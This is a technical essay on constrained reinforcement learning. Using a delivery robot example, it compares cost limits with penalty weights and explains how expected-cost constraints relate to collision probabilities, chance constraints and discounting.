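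The result weakens the case for limits in one respect, because it means that a limit does not lead to a different kind of optimum. The robot could avoid contact completely by taking the wide route, for a return of 60. Under a limit of 2, the optimal policy uses the whole allowance, because contact earns it an additional 23.3. The agent can still trade collisions for reward until their average cost reaches the limit. The multiplier is the price at that point: raising the limit from 2 to 3 would increase the best return by 3.33. (The multiplier at a stricter limit similarly bounds how much return the designer would lose by tightening to it.)

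The main advantage of a limit is that its units are meaningful to the designer. An engineer can check whether a robot meets a limit of two unsafe steps per trip, but needs the reward function and the table of routes to interpret a penalty weight of 5. Ramirez and colleagues add that this makes a designer accountable, because anyone can see that raising a limit from 1 to 4 relaxes a safety requirement. Lowering a weight from 5 to 3 has the same effect on the delivery robot but looks like routine tuning.

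Each cost limit has a matching penalty weight, but Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) point out in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that the weight depends on the transition probabilities, which the designer doesn't know. A designer who finds a good weight may lose nothing by using it, and researchers found in 2026 that a well-tuned penalty can match a constrained method.

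Penalties can also represent more kinds of cost limit if the agent tracks its accumulated cost. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) adds this running total to the state and penalizes the agent when it violates the cost constraint. Reward penalties can then represent limits on the expected cost, the probability of a high total cost, and the average cost of the worst episodes.

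### Where training departs from the theory

The zero-gap theorem requires bounded rewards and at least one policy whose expected cost is strictly below the limit. The second requirement, Slater's condition, is easy to meet when the limit is 2. It fails when the limit is 0, because an indicator cost can never total less than 0. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a limit of 0, which most directly expresses "never touch the crate".

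The comparison also depends on whether policies can be random. Suppose an engineer wants the robot to behave predictably and so allows only fixed routes, including a fourth with a return of 81 and a cost of 2. This is now the best route under a limit of 2, but no penalty weight makes it the best choice, because it beats the middle route only if the weight is below 1 and the close route only if the weight is above 4.5, and both can't be true at once. Ramirez and colleagues describe the same failure in general terms, showing that fixed weights cannot reach the parts of the trade-off curve that dip inward.

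A neural network can represent random policies only approximately. If a network can come within $\epsilon$ of any policy, measured by the difference in action probabilities, Paternain and colleagues bound the loss in value by $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$ times a factor that grows with the multipliers and the largest possible reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, the bound is $100\epsilon$ times that factor. A larger network can reduce $\epsilon$, so this is probably the least worrying departure.

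The convergence proof also makes a stronger assumption, that the learning algorithm comes close to the best possible policy for every multiplier. Algorithms that follow gradients can get stuck at a worse policy. Paternain and colleagues argue that the assumption is "not unreasonable" because these algorithms perform well in practice. This is sensible as a working assumption, but it does not guarantee the result for a particular robot. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019), which also presents the theorem, acknowledges that the theorem does not make every constrained problem solvable.

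The gap can also reappear if the designer is unsure how the world behaves. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives a counterexample in which a transition probability may lie anywhere in a range and the policy must allow for the worst case. The gap is positive in this example and vanishes when the range shrinks to a single value. A delivery robot that must stay within its limit on both dry and wet floors faces this kind of problem.

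Even when the gap is zero, the right multiplier may not produce the right policy. At a weight of 3.33, the close route has the same penalized reward as the optimal mixture, although its cost is twice the limit. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues construct a more extreme case. An agent moves between a base and two sites. It must spend at least a third of its time at each site and as much of the rest as possible at the base. From the base it must go to one of the sites, and from a site it can either stay or return. The optimal policy chooses between the two available actions with equal probability, so the agent spends a third of its time at each place.

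Weights can replace the requirements, with a step at the base earning 1. If both sites earn less than 1, the agent spends half its time at the base, which leaves too little time for the sites. If a site earns more than 1, the agent stays permanently at whichever site earns more. If both earn exactly 1, every policy is equally good, so the weights don't indicate which one to choose. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues expect such ties to be common, because a penalized problem always has an optimal policy without randomness, while a constrained problem often needs a random one.

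An engineer therefore cannot stop primal-dual training at an arbitrary point and assume that the latest policy meets the cost limit. In the example with three routes, stopping after one in every three rounds would leave the robot with the close route and a cost of 4. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues instead train a policy that takes the multiplier as an input, and they keep updating the multiplier after deployment. The robot would then keep switching between routes and meet the limit on average over many trips.

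Cycling also makes training less safe, and safety during training was part of the original argument for constraints. When the multiplier starts at 0, the delivery robot takes the close route for four rounds before the penalty is large enough to change its behaviour. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, note that oscillation and overshoot cause agents to violate constraints during training. The standard multiplier is essentially a running total of past excesses, so it responds late. Stooke et al. dampen the swings by adding a term for the current excess and another for how fast the cost is changing, as engineers do in industrial controllers.

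*How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) reports that oscillating multipliers still frequently destabilize methods that learn from stored experience. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes a different controller for the multiplier.

The designer also has to choose the multiplier's starting value and step size. According to OmniSafe, Lagrangian algorithms are sensitive to both. High values can lead to low reward, and low values can lead to violations. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes the same dilemma for the multiplier itself. A limit therefore still requires some of the tuning it was supposed to remove. Ramirez and colleagues reply that a poor step size means solving the right problem badly, while a poor penalty weight means solving the wrong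 problem. The distinction is useful because the result can still be checked against the limit, but this doesn't protect people near the robot while the multiplier is still rising.

### Does a limit only move the specification problem?

The comparison so far takes the cost function as given. Ray and colleagues answer the criticism that constraints only move the specification problem elsewhere. This criticism comes from research on alignment, the problem of getting an agent to behave as its user intends. Many alignment researchers distrust hand-written specifications because these tend to leave out some unsafe behaviours and accidentally encourage others.

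The critique is right that a limit protects only what the cost function covers. For example, the vase without a cost in Safety-Gymnasium's course would be unprotected even under a limit of 0. But a penalty uses the same cost function and would leave the same things unprotected, so the critique gives no reason to prefer penalties to limits.

Ray and colleagues suggested learning costs from human data, and researchers have since done this for language models. Wachi and colleagues cite one example, Safe RLHF, which uses human feedback to balance helpfulness against harmlessness. Ramirez and colleagues list Safe RLHF among the applications of Lagrangian training with a safety threshold. Wachi and colleagues also mention work that states constraints in natural language.

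However, learning the cost can undermine the limit's main advantage, which is that people can interpret its unit. Suppose a neural network learns to score each step for danger from people's judgments of videos of the delivery robot. A total of 2 could then mean two collisions, or forty passes that each scored 0.05. The limit would be interpretable only if the scores were accurate probabilities, for example of a person calling the step unsafe, and the designer would have to test their accuracy separately.

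Ray and colleagues conjecture that costs are easier to reuse than rewards. They reason that separating what an agent should do from what it should avoid helps learning. The example with three routes supports a modest version of the conjecture, since doubling the rewards changed the meaning of the penalty weight but not of the limit. But reusing a cost function doesn't guarantee that the safe behaviour carries over, because an agent retrained for a new task may forget how to satisfy the old constraints. Ray and colleagues list this as an open problem.

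## What does a limit on expected cost permit?

An expected-cost constraint lets safe steps offset unsafe ones, and low-cost episodes offset high-cost ones. The expected cost also contains a third average, over starting situations, which allows the same kind of offsetting. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) splits the expected cost by starting state. Without discounting, the formula is

$$J_c(\pi) = \sum_{s} \mu(s)\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c_t \;\middle|\; s_0 = s\right],$$

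where $\mu(s)$ is the probability that an episode starts in state $s$. The expectation now covers only episodes with the same start, and the outer sum averages over the starts. (The inner sum acts as an average because the delivery robot's episodes all last 100 steps, so a limit of one unsafe step per episode is also a limit of 1% of steps.)

### Offsetting between steps

Under policy B, the delivery robot brushes the crate for exactly one step in every episode, and the other 99 steps are safe. The total cost of each episode is therefore 1, which a limit of 1 allows. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, object to cumulative limits because a policy can violate safety in every episode and still be acceptable, as long as the amount stays under the threshold. Policy B would pass even if the limit applied to each episode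 separately instead of to the average over episodes.

The total also ignores the order of the steps. Twenty unsafe steps cost 20 whether the robot scrapes along the crate for two seconds straight or briefly touches it 20 separate times. In *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) give the example of an agent that tries to get close to the centre of a circle it should not enter. Two of its paths have similar total costs, but the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps is 8 on one path and 3 on the other. They argue that a long violation does more harm than a few short ones and teaches the agent less about where the boundary lies.

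Eckel and colleagues propose a metric called *expected maximum consecutive cost steps* (EMCC). For each episode, they divide the length of the longest run of unsafe steps by the length of the episode. The highest value in a batch of training episodes is the batch's score, and EMCC is the average score over many batches. They compute it separately for each third of training and average only the highest scores, to focus on the riskiest behaviour.

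They compared five algorithms on four versions of the circle task and three tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, with three training runs each. In the hardest circle task, constrained policy optimization (CPO), the algorithm of Achiam and colleagues, spent 11% of its training steps in the forbidden region, as did WCSAC, which limits the average cost of the worst episodes. But in the last third of training, EMCC was 0.20 for CPO and 0.50 for WCSAC, equivalent to runs of 10 and 25 consecutive steps in a 50-step episode. The true difference may be larger, because the maximum was taken over ten episodes per batch for CPO but only one for WCSAC, and the maximum of ten values tends to be higher.

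The metric describes training, and the finished policies ranked in the opposite order. WCSAC's had an average cost of 0.01, while CPO's averaged 8.28, above the limit of 5.

A policy that ignores the constraint can also score well on EMCC. In three of the four circle tasks, TRPO-Lag, an algorithm that uses a Lagrange multiplier, learned to go straight through the forbidden region. Its final policies had a total cost of at least 9 per episode, yet it had the lowest EMCC in the last third of training, between 0.18 and 0.22. The EMCC is low because a direct crossing is short, and nine steps out of 50 give a value of 0.18. Eckel and colleagues reply that an engineer would notice the problem by also checking the total cost, which stays above the limit.

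The metric distinguishes the delivery robot's two policies. A batch that includes one of policy A's collisions scores 0.20, and every batch from policy B scores 0.01. These scores make B look safer, but A is safer if a single touch breaks what is in the crate. The metric also does not measure how hard the robot hits or how many shorter runs occur besides the longest one.

Dividing by episode length also has a drawback, because the same two-second scrape scores 0.20 in a 100-step episode and 0.02 in a 1,000-step episode. Eckel and colleagues divide by length because an agent that falls over early has little time to accumulate cost and can look safe. In a hopping task, TRPO-Lag had a lower total cost than a rival algorithm early in training, but its episodes were much shorter and its EMCC was higher.

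### Offsetting between episodes

Policy A meets the limit only because cost is averaged over episodes. Each collision has a cost of 20, but there are 19 collision-free episodes for every collision, so the average is 1. A limit of 1 on the cost of each episode would exclude policy A but still allow policy B.

A robot might not know in advance which episode will go wrong. However, *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the agent has a warning and the optimal policy disregards it. A rover can drive through either of two tunnels. One offers more reward but has a 50% chance of being rocky, and the other is certain to be clear. Rocks damage the wheels, at a cost of 10, and the limit on expected cost is 5. Before choosing, the rover gets a sensor reading that is correct 80% of the time.

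If the reading indicates rocks, the expected cost of the rewarding tunnel is $0.8 \times 10 = 8$. Otherwise it is $0.2 \times 10 = 2$. Each reading occurs half the time, so always taking the rewarding tunnel has an expected cost of exactly 5. This policy is optimal in a simplified version of the problem, with an expected reward of 12 compared with 10 for choosing the clear tunnel at the outset. In half of all runs, the rover enters a tunnel with an expected cost of 8 even though a safe alternative is available. Ho and colleagues call this "stochastic self-destruction" and attribute it to the constraint itself, so a better algorithm would not remove it.

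Violations can also cancel out between training episodes, while the policy is still changing. In the earlier example with three routes and a limit of 2, primal-dual training ended in a cycle with costs of 1, 1 and 4. These differ from the limit by −1, −1 and +2, which add up to zero. If we count only the excesses, the total grows by 2 every cycle.

*Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Müller, Ramponi and colleagues, 2023) points out that the guarantees then known for Lagrangian algorithms in fixed-length episodes allowed this cancellation. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) shows that this happens in practice. In small, randomly generated problems, the standard algorithms could keep accumulating violations at a steady rate, while modified versions did not.

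### Offsetting between starting situations

Suppose nine in ten of the delivery robot's trips start in a wide aisle, where it never touches anything, and the rest start in a narrow aisle, where it averages 10 unsafe steps per trip. The expected cost is 1 unsafe step per trip. People who work in the narrow aisle are exposed to ten times that on each trip there, and if the operator moves the robot to a warehouse with only narrow aisles, the expected cost rises to 10 even though the policy hasn't changed.

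*Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (Bagci, Yalcindag and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem for air strikes. In its first example, a planner may break a safety limit in at most 5% of decisions and faces two equally likely situations, one easy and one hard. A risky plan earns a reward of 1.0 and breaks a limit 60% of the time. A cautious plan earns 0.8 and breaks a limit 10% of the time in the hard situation and never in the easy one. Deferring the decision earns 0.3 and is always safe.

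| What the 5% limit applies to | Easy situation | Hard situation | Mean reward | Violations in the hard situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Risky plan | Risky plan | 1.00 | 60% |
| The average over both situations | Cautious plan | Cautious plan | 0.80 | 10% |
| The plan chosen in each situation | Cautious plan | Defer | 0.55 | 0% |

The CMDP corresponds to the middle row. All of the permitted violations occur in the hard situation, at twice the intended rate.

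Bagci and colleagues tested seven learning algorithms in a commercial wargame simulator. Each algorithm had three training runs of 8,000 missions, spread evenly over five scenarios. In each mission, the policy chose one of 8,640 plans and the simulator ran it. The cost was 1 if too many crewed aircraft were lost, or if any aircraft returned with too little fuel or entered closed airspace, and 0 otherwise. Each mission has only one decision and one cost, so a low cost at one step can't offset a high cost at another, and the expected cost is the probability of a violation.

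Four of the algorithms limited the average violation rate to 5%, and training with them produced 12 policies. Bagci and colleagues tested each policy on 200 new missions per scenario, using the plan to which the policy assigned the highest probability. Two policies met the limit overall, with violation rates of 3.4% and 3.9%, but each policy's violations all occurred in one of the five scenarios, where the rates were 17.0% and 19.5% respectively.

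The expected-cost constraint strictly applies to plans drawn at random from the policy. When tested with such plans, seven of the 12 policies were within 5% on average, but four of those seven exceeded 5% in at least one scenario. Unfinished training may explain some of this, since half of the runs had not reached the limit when training ended. A limit on the average also doesn't force a policy to concentrate its violations in particular scenarios. Two of the four algorithms stayed within 5% in every scenario when they used their most probable plans.

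HardNet-PPO, the algorithm that Bagci and colleagues propose, applies the limit to each scenario by restricting the policy to plans that a learned risk model rates as safe enough. Its violation rate was at most 3% in every scenario, with either way of choosing plans, and its mean reward of 0.574 was close to the 0.581 of the best algorithm with an average limit. But a policy can also achieve a low violation rate by learning to do nothing. In two of the scenarios, HardNet-PPO recommended not flying at all in two of its three training runs, although each scenario had an effective plan without violations.

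*Feasible Actor-Critic* proposes a separate cost limit for every starting state. If the expected cost from each starting state is at most $d$, the average across them is too, but the average can be at most $d$ even when some starting states have a higher expected cost. Each limit still applies to an average over the steps of an episode and over repeated episodes from the same starting state.

### Why the best policy may toss a coin

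With the three routes and a limit of 2, the best policy was a random mixture that used the whole limit. The same happens when one route is completely safe. Suppose the robot can choose only between a safe route, with a return of 60 and no contact with the crate, and a risky one, with a return of 100 and an average of 4 unsafe steps. With a cost limit of 1, the best policy takes the risky route on a quarter of its trips. Its expected return is 70 and its expected cost is 1.

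An optimal policy needs little randomness. For a single constraint and a fixed starting state, *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (2011) cites a result that some optimal policy randomizes in at most one state, between two actions, if rewards and costs have the same discount factor. For long-run averages with $K$ constraints, *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves that some optimal policy randomizes in at most $K$ states.

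Even so, *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2024) objects to randomized policies on the grounds that automated systems need to be predictable. Its example is a self-driving car that changes lanes at random. Finding the best policy without randomness is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently, but the paper presents an efficient way to approximate it.

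Always choosing a random policy's most probable action can exceed the cost limit. With a limit of 3 in the two-route example, the best policy takes the risky route with probability 3/4, so a robot that always takes the more probable route has an expected cost of 4. *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) instead trains a deterministic policy with random noise added to its actions or parameters, then removes the noise. It proves that, under certain assumptions, this leads to the best deterministic policy.

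A policy without randomness can still offset high risk in one situation with low risk in another. The rover that ignores its sensor follows a fixed rule, and so does a robot that always hits the crate in the narrow aisle. Separate limits for each situation still allow random mixing between plans. In the air-mission example, a planner who tosses a coin between the cautious plan and deferring in the hard situation has a violation rate of 5% there, although the cautious plan fails 10% of the time when used.

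### Two meanings of "high probability"

Papers on safe reinforcement learning often guarantee safety "with high probability". In much of the literature, this means that the *average* cost is probably under the limit, not that the robot will probably complete an episode without a collision. Chen and colleagues use the phrase in the second sense, requiring their policies to keep the whole episode inside the safe set with probability at least $1-\delta$.

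In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) present an algorithm for cases where a robot's response to its actions isn't known exactly. The algorithm samples many possible models of the robot's dynamics and requires the expected cost to stay below a slightly tightened limit in every one. With enough samples, at least one model is probably close to the truth. They prove that, with probability at least $1-2\delta$, every policy the algorithm selects has an expected cost of at most $d$. They note that this is "not a guarantee that every realized trajectory has cost at most $d$".

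The two guarantees can be written side by side:

$$\Pr_{\text{learning}}\bigl[J_c(\pi) \le d\bigr] \ge 1-2\delta \qquad\qquad \Pr_{\text{episode}}\bigl[s_t \text{ is safe for } t = 0,\dots,T\bigr] \ge 1-\delta$$

The probability on the left concerns the learning process, including the data and the sampled models, while the one on the right concerns what happens on a single trip. Policy B has an expected cost of exactly 1, so with a limit of 1 an engineer can be certain that it satisfies the condition on the left, even though it hits the crate on every trip.

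More data can make an engineer more confident that a policy's average cost is under the limit, but it doesn't make the policy's next trip safer. A 5% chance of collision per trip leads to about 50 collisions in a thousand trips, whereas a 5% chance that learning produced a bad policy applies once, to all thousand trips.

Some statements include both kinds of probability. Bagci and colleagues calculate that it takes at least 59 trials without a violation to show, with 95% confidence, that a plan violates a limit at most 5% of the time. The 95% describes the strength of the evidence, and the 5% is the risk on each mission.

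### When an average is the right measure

This offsetting is harmless for some costs. If every trip wears down the robot's wheels a little, the maintenance bill depends only on the total wear, not on which steps, trips or aisles caused it. The same is true of electricity costs, and roughly true of briefly exceeding a speed limit. Ho and colleagues give a rover's energy budget as a typical use of expected-cost limits.

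A limit on expected cost controls a harm only if the harm adds up in the same way as the cost. For example, a limit on average energy use controls the electricity bill, but it doesn't stop a robot from running out of battery during an unusually long trip.

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) adopts the CMDP because it is flexible and can express several notions of safety. For example, a CMDP can limit the probability of collision, which equals the expected total of the earlier cost for first contact.

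A stronger argument is that some risk is unavoidable. When wheels can slip and sensors can be wrong, a rule against any violation in any episode might keep the robot from moving at all. In the rover example, such a rule would forbid entering the rewarding tunnel even when the sensor indicates that it is clear, because the chance of rocks is still 20%. Ho and colleagues consider worst-case limits overly conservative for this reason. Chen and colleagues call safety in every possible episode an ambitious goal, and *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) calls guaranteeing perfect safety impractical.

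This is a good reason to tolerate some probability of harm, but it doesn't justify every kind of averaging. A designer who accepts a 5% chance of collision can still require that limit in both the narrow aisle and the wide one, and can count collisions instead of unsafe steps.

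## When does a limit on expected cost bound the chance of a collision?

Suppose the delivery robot's designer will accept contact with the crate on at most 5% of trips. Policies A and B both have an expected cost of 1, but A just meets this requirement, while B touches the crate on every trip. The designer therefore can't determine the collision probability from the expected cost alone. But the expected cost does put an upper bound on that probability, and a strict enough cost limit makes the bound low enough to be useful.

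### The union bound

Write $U_t$ for the event that the robot is in an unsafe state at step $t$. An episode contains a collision if at least one of the events $U_0, \dots, U_T$ happens. The probability that at least one of them happens is never greater than the sum of their separate probabilities, because the sum counts an episode once for every event that happens in it. Mathematicians call this the *union bound*, or Boole's inequality. With an indicator cost, $c_t$ is 1 when $U_t$ happens and 0 otherwise, so the probability of $U_t$ equals the expected value of $c_t$. Therefore

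$$\Pr(\text{collision}) = \Pr(U_0 \text{ or } \dots \text{ or } U_T) \;\le\; \sum_{t=0}^{T} \Pr(U_t) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c_t\right] = J_c(\pi).$$

The collision probability is at most the expected number of unsafe steps. If the designer sets the cost limit $d$ equal to the acceptable collision probability $\delta$, here 0.05, every feasible policy meets the requirement. This holds however the robot moves, even if the unsafe steps are not independent, but it requires an indicator cost and no discounting.

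Wachi and colleagues present this argument in their survey and trace it to a 2015 paper by Ono and colleagues on planning for space robots. They call the limit on unsafe steps a *conservative approximation* of the chance constraint: every policy that satisfies the limit also satisfies the chance constraint, but the reverse may not hold. (The wording of their theorem refers to a formulation with a separate limit at each step, but the proof concerns the total.)

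A simple identity shows how far the cap can be from the truth. Let $p$ be the collision probability and $m$ the average number of unsafe steps in an episode that has at least one. Then

$$J_c(\pi) = p \, m.$$

If each time step in collision has a cost of 1, the expected cost per episode is $J_c = pm$, where $p$ is the probability that an episode includes a collision and $m$ is the average number of collision steps in episodes that include one. Policy A collides in 5% of episodes, for 20 steps each time, and policy B collides in every episode for one step, so both have an expected cost of 1. Since $m$ is at least 1, $p$ is at most $J_c$. This bound is exact when $m = 1$, as with policy B, and 20 times too high when $m = 20$, as with policy A.

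Setting the limit to 0.05 × 20 = 1, based on observations of policy A, would not reliably correct for this, because $m$ depends on the policy and training changes the policy. Under that limit, training could also produce policy B, which has shorter but far more frequent contacts.

The bound is also uninformative if the limit is 1 or more, since no probability exceeds 1. A benchmark limit of 25 on the total cost of a 1,000-step episode is 500 times the 0.05 that would guarantee a collision probability of at most 5%.

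### The tightened limit

A limit of 0.05 on the share of unsafe steps allows 5 unsafe steps in a 100-step trip. Policy B meets this limit because it is safe in 99% of its steps, yet it hits the crate on every trip. "Safe in 95% of steps" is therefore a different requirement from "safe with probability 95%", although it seems a natural way to express it.

Paternain and colleagues start from this average share of safe steps and work out how much to raise it. Their theorem for episodes of fixed length replaces $1-\delta$ with

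$$1 - \frac{\delta}{T+1}.$$

For the delivery robot, the required share of safe steps rises from 95% to 99.95%. This is the same condition as before, because 0.05% of 100 steps is 0.05 unsafe steps per trip. In a 1,000-step episode, the required share would be 99.995%, but the limit on the expected number of unsafe steps would still be 0.05.

Paternain and colleagues also distinguish their requirement from a weaker one that limits the chance of being unsafe at each step separately. If each of the 100 steps has a 5% chance of being unsafe, and the steps are independent, the robot completes only 0.6% of its trips without contact. If the chance at each step is 0.05%, contact occurs on 4.9% of trips, just under the union bound of 5%. The bound is nearly exact for rare, independent violations. But real contacts tend to come in runs, because a robot touching the crate now will probably still be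 touching it a tenth of a second later.

The tightened limit is stricter than the 5% requirement when contacts last more than one step. Policy A meets the requirement but averages 1 unsafe step per trip, 20 times the limit. To meet the limit with contacts that still last 20 steps, it could hit the crate on at most 0.25% of trips, whereas a robot whose contacts last one step could hit it on 5%.

Such a rare collision rate is also harder to verify. A robot that collides on 1 trip in 400 has a 37% chance of completing 400 test trips without a collision, which would give an estimated cost of zero. One collision would give an estimate of 20/400, exactly at the limit, and a second would double it. Training algorithms estimate the cost from batches of episodes, so their estimates are noisy in the same way.

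The tightened problem may have no solution. Paternain and colleagues show that it has one if some policy keeps the collision probability at or below $\delta/(T+1)$, which is 1 trip in 2,000 for the delivery robot. This condition is sufficient because a collision can last at most $T+1$ steps. A policy with shorter collisions can collide more often and still stay within the limit, so the condition isn't necessary.

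Like the cost limit, the guarantee applies to the average over starting situations. If one trip in ten starts in the narrow aisle and the others never involve contact, an overall limit of 0.05 allows an average of 0.5 unsafe steps per narrow-aisle trip, so the robot could hit the crate on half of those trips.

### How much reward the tightened limit gives up

The chance constraint lies between two cost limits. A policy that collides in at most a share $\delta$ of episodes has unsafe steps only in those episodes, and at most $T+1$ of them in each. Its expected cost is therefore at most $\delta(T+1)$. Together with the union bound, this gives

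$$J_c(\pi) \le \delta \;\;\Longrightarrow\;\; \Pr(\text{collision}) \le \delta \;\;\Longrightarrow\;\; J_c(\pi) \le \delta\,(T+1).$$

Chen and colleagues describe these as three nested sets of feasible policies. For the delivery robot, the smallest set contains the policies with an expected cost of at most 0.05, and the largest contains those with an expected cost of at most 5.

| Condition | Policy A | Policy B |
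|---|---|---|
| At most 0.05 unsafe steps per trip on average | fails | fails |
| Contact on at most 5% of trips | passes | fails |
| At most 5 unsafe steps per trip on average | passes | passes |

Any policy that violates the loosest condition also violates the chance constraint. For example, a robot that averages 6 unsafe steps per trip must collide on more than 5% of trips. Likewise, a policy whose average cost exceeds the benchmark limit of 25 in 1,000-step episodes must be unsafe at some point in more than 2.5% of them.

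Because the sets are nested, the best return under the chance constraint lies between the best returns under the two limits. Chen and colleagues use this to bound the reward that a designer gives up by training with the tightened limit:

$$\hat P^\star \;\le\; P^\star \;\le\; \hat P^\star + \hat\lambda^\star\,\delta\,\frac{T}{T+1}.$$

$P^\star$ is the highest expected return of any policy that satisfies the chance constraint, and $\hat P^\star$ is the highest under the tightened limit. The optimal Lagrange multiplier for the tightened problem, $\hat\lambda^\star$, is the rate at which the best return would rise if the designer lowered the required share of safe steps. The remaining factor, $\delta T/(T+1)$, is the difference between the two required shares, $1-\delta/(T+1)$ and $1-\delta$.

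Relaxing a limit brings less and less additional return. The multiplier measures how fast return rises as the limit is relaxed, so it is highest at the strict limit. Multiplying that value by the difference between the strict and loose limits therefore gives an upper bound on the gain in return. This argument uses the zero duality gap of expected-cost problems and assumes that the agent can represent every possible policy. Chen and colleagues note that a neural network that can only approximate every policy adds a small error.

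In the penalty example, the wide route has a return of 60 and no contact, the middle route has a return of 80 and a cost of 1, and the close route has a return of 90 and a cost of 4. Suppose these routes and random mixtures of them are the only policies. Under the tightened limit, the robot can take the middle route on 5% of trips and the wide route on the rest, for an average return of 61. The best return under the chance constraint depends on how the contact is distributed across trips.

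| | Contact in rare 20-step scrapes | Brief contact on every trip |
|---|---|---|
| Collision probability, middle route | 5% | 100% |
| Collision probability, close route | 20% | 100% |
| Best return, tightened limit | 61 | 61 |
| Best return, 5% chance constraint | 80 | 61.5 |

If scrapes are rare, the robot could always take the middle route and still meet the 5% requirement, so the tightened limit reduces the robot's reward by 19. If the robot makes brief contact on every trip, the tightened limit reduces its reward by only 0.5.

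The formula gives the same answer in both cases. Near the tightened limit, allowing one more unsafe step per trip is worth 20, so allowing one more percentage point of unsafe steps is also worth 20 and $\hat\lambda^\star$ is 2,000. The bound on the loss is 2,000 × 0.05 × 0.99 = 99, which puts $P^\star$ between 61 and 160, although no route earns more than 90. The bound is loose because each extra unit of cost is worth 20 only up to a cost of 1. It is worth 3.33 between costs of 1 and 4, and nothing beyond 4.

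Chen and colleagues also found that the bound could be conservative in simulation. In a navigation task with five obstacles, the bound tightened as the required safety level rose. In another task, with one large obstacle and a less flexible family of policies, the bound showed no such trend. They attribute the difference to the multiplier, which is larger when the constraint is harder to satisfy.

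As $\delta$ approaches zero, the two cost limits approach each other, and at zero all three conditions mean that the robot never touches the crate.

### Charging only for the first contact

The union bound is loose only because an episode can contain several unsafe steps. If only the first contact in an episode incurs a cost, and that cost is 1, the expected total equals the collision probability. A limit of 0.05 then permits exactly the policies whose collision probability is at most 0.05. Policy A is feasible, policy B is not, and the robot can earn the full 80 in the example with rare scrapes.

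In *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, first published in 2005, Peter Geibel and Fritz Wysotzki define a policy's risk as the probability of entering an *error state*, which is a state that is undesirable or dangerous to enter. They look for good policies whose risk is below a threshold that the user chooses. They express this risk as a second cumulative return, which turns the problem into a constrained Markov decision process. The cost limit is then the highest acceptable probability of entering an error state.

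A designer can make the cost occur only once by ending the episode at the first contact, which is also realistic for a drone that breaks when it hits a wall. But the event that incurs the cost must also be the one that ends the episode. In the drone experiment of Mestres and colleagues, the unsafe set includes a margin around each obstacle, but entering that margin doesn't end the episode. The drone can therefore spend many steps in the unsafe set, so the expected cost is only an upper bound on the probability of entering the margin.

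Ending the episode at a collision can also give the robot an incentive to collide. Suppose the delivery robot receives a reward of −1 for every step until it delivers its load, which normally takes 80 steps. If it drives into the crate after 10 steps and the episode ends, its return is −10 instead of −80. A 5% limit on the chance of a collision allows it to do this deliberately on one trip in 20, which raises its expected return from −80 to −76.5.

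Many navigation tasks give a negative reward at each step. Chen and colleagues use one in which the reward is minus the squared distance to the goal, so an agent that starts at (1, 9) with the goal at (8.5, 1.5) receives −112.5 at its starting position. Their episodes have a fixed length, but if contact ended them, an agent far from the goal could avoid a large loss by hitting the nearest obstacle. A designer can remove this incentive by subtracting, at contact, at least as much as the agent could have lost in the remaining steps.

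With positive step rewards the effect reverses. If the robot earns 1 per step in a 100-step episode, a collision after 10 steps forfeits a reward of 90, while one in the last step forfeits nothing. Ending the episode then acts as an extra penalty on top of the limit, and the designer hasn't chosen its size. The robot also gets no practice at stopping or backing away after a collision, which a real robot has to do when it bumps into a crate.

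The memory flag described earlier avoids these problems because the episode continues after contact. Since the flag is part of the state, the result is still an ordinary CMDP, and the same algorithms apply. But contact after the first touch adds no cost, so the best policy will push straight through if that is the fastest way to finish the trip. A separate limit on the total number of contact steps would discourage this. That limit could be much looser than 0.05 because it does not need to bound the collision probability.

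A compromise is to assign a cost of 1 whenever a new contact begins, meaning the robot is touching the crate now but wasn't in the previous step. This requires memory of only one step. The expected cost is then the average number of separate collisions per trip, so it still bounds the collision probability. The gap between the two depends on how many times the robot hits the crate on trips with a collision, which is often far fewer than 20. Policy A would have an expected cost of 0.05, and a trip on which the robot hit the crate, backed off and hit it again would have a cost of 2.

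### What discounting does to the guarantee

The argument so far weights all steps equally. Many algorithms instead discount the cost as they do the reward, multiplying the cost at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$. The survey by Wachi and colleagues defines its limit on unsafe states with a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1, although the theorem connecting this limit to collisions requires $\gamma = 1$.

Discounting is equivalent to ending the episode at a random time. Suppose the episode continues after each step with probability $\gamma$ and otherwise stops. To reach step $t$, it must continue $t$ times, which has probability $\gamma^t$. The expected discounted cost is therefore the expected number of unsafe steps before the episode ends. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the episode lasts 100 steps on average but has only a 37% chance of reaching step 99.

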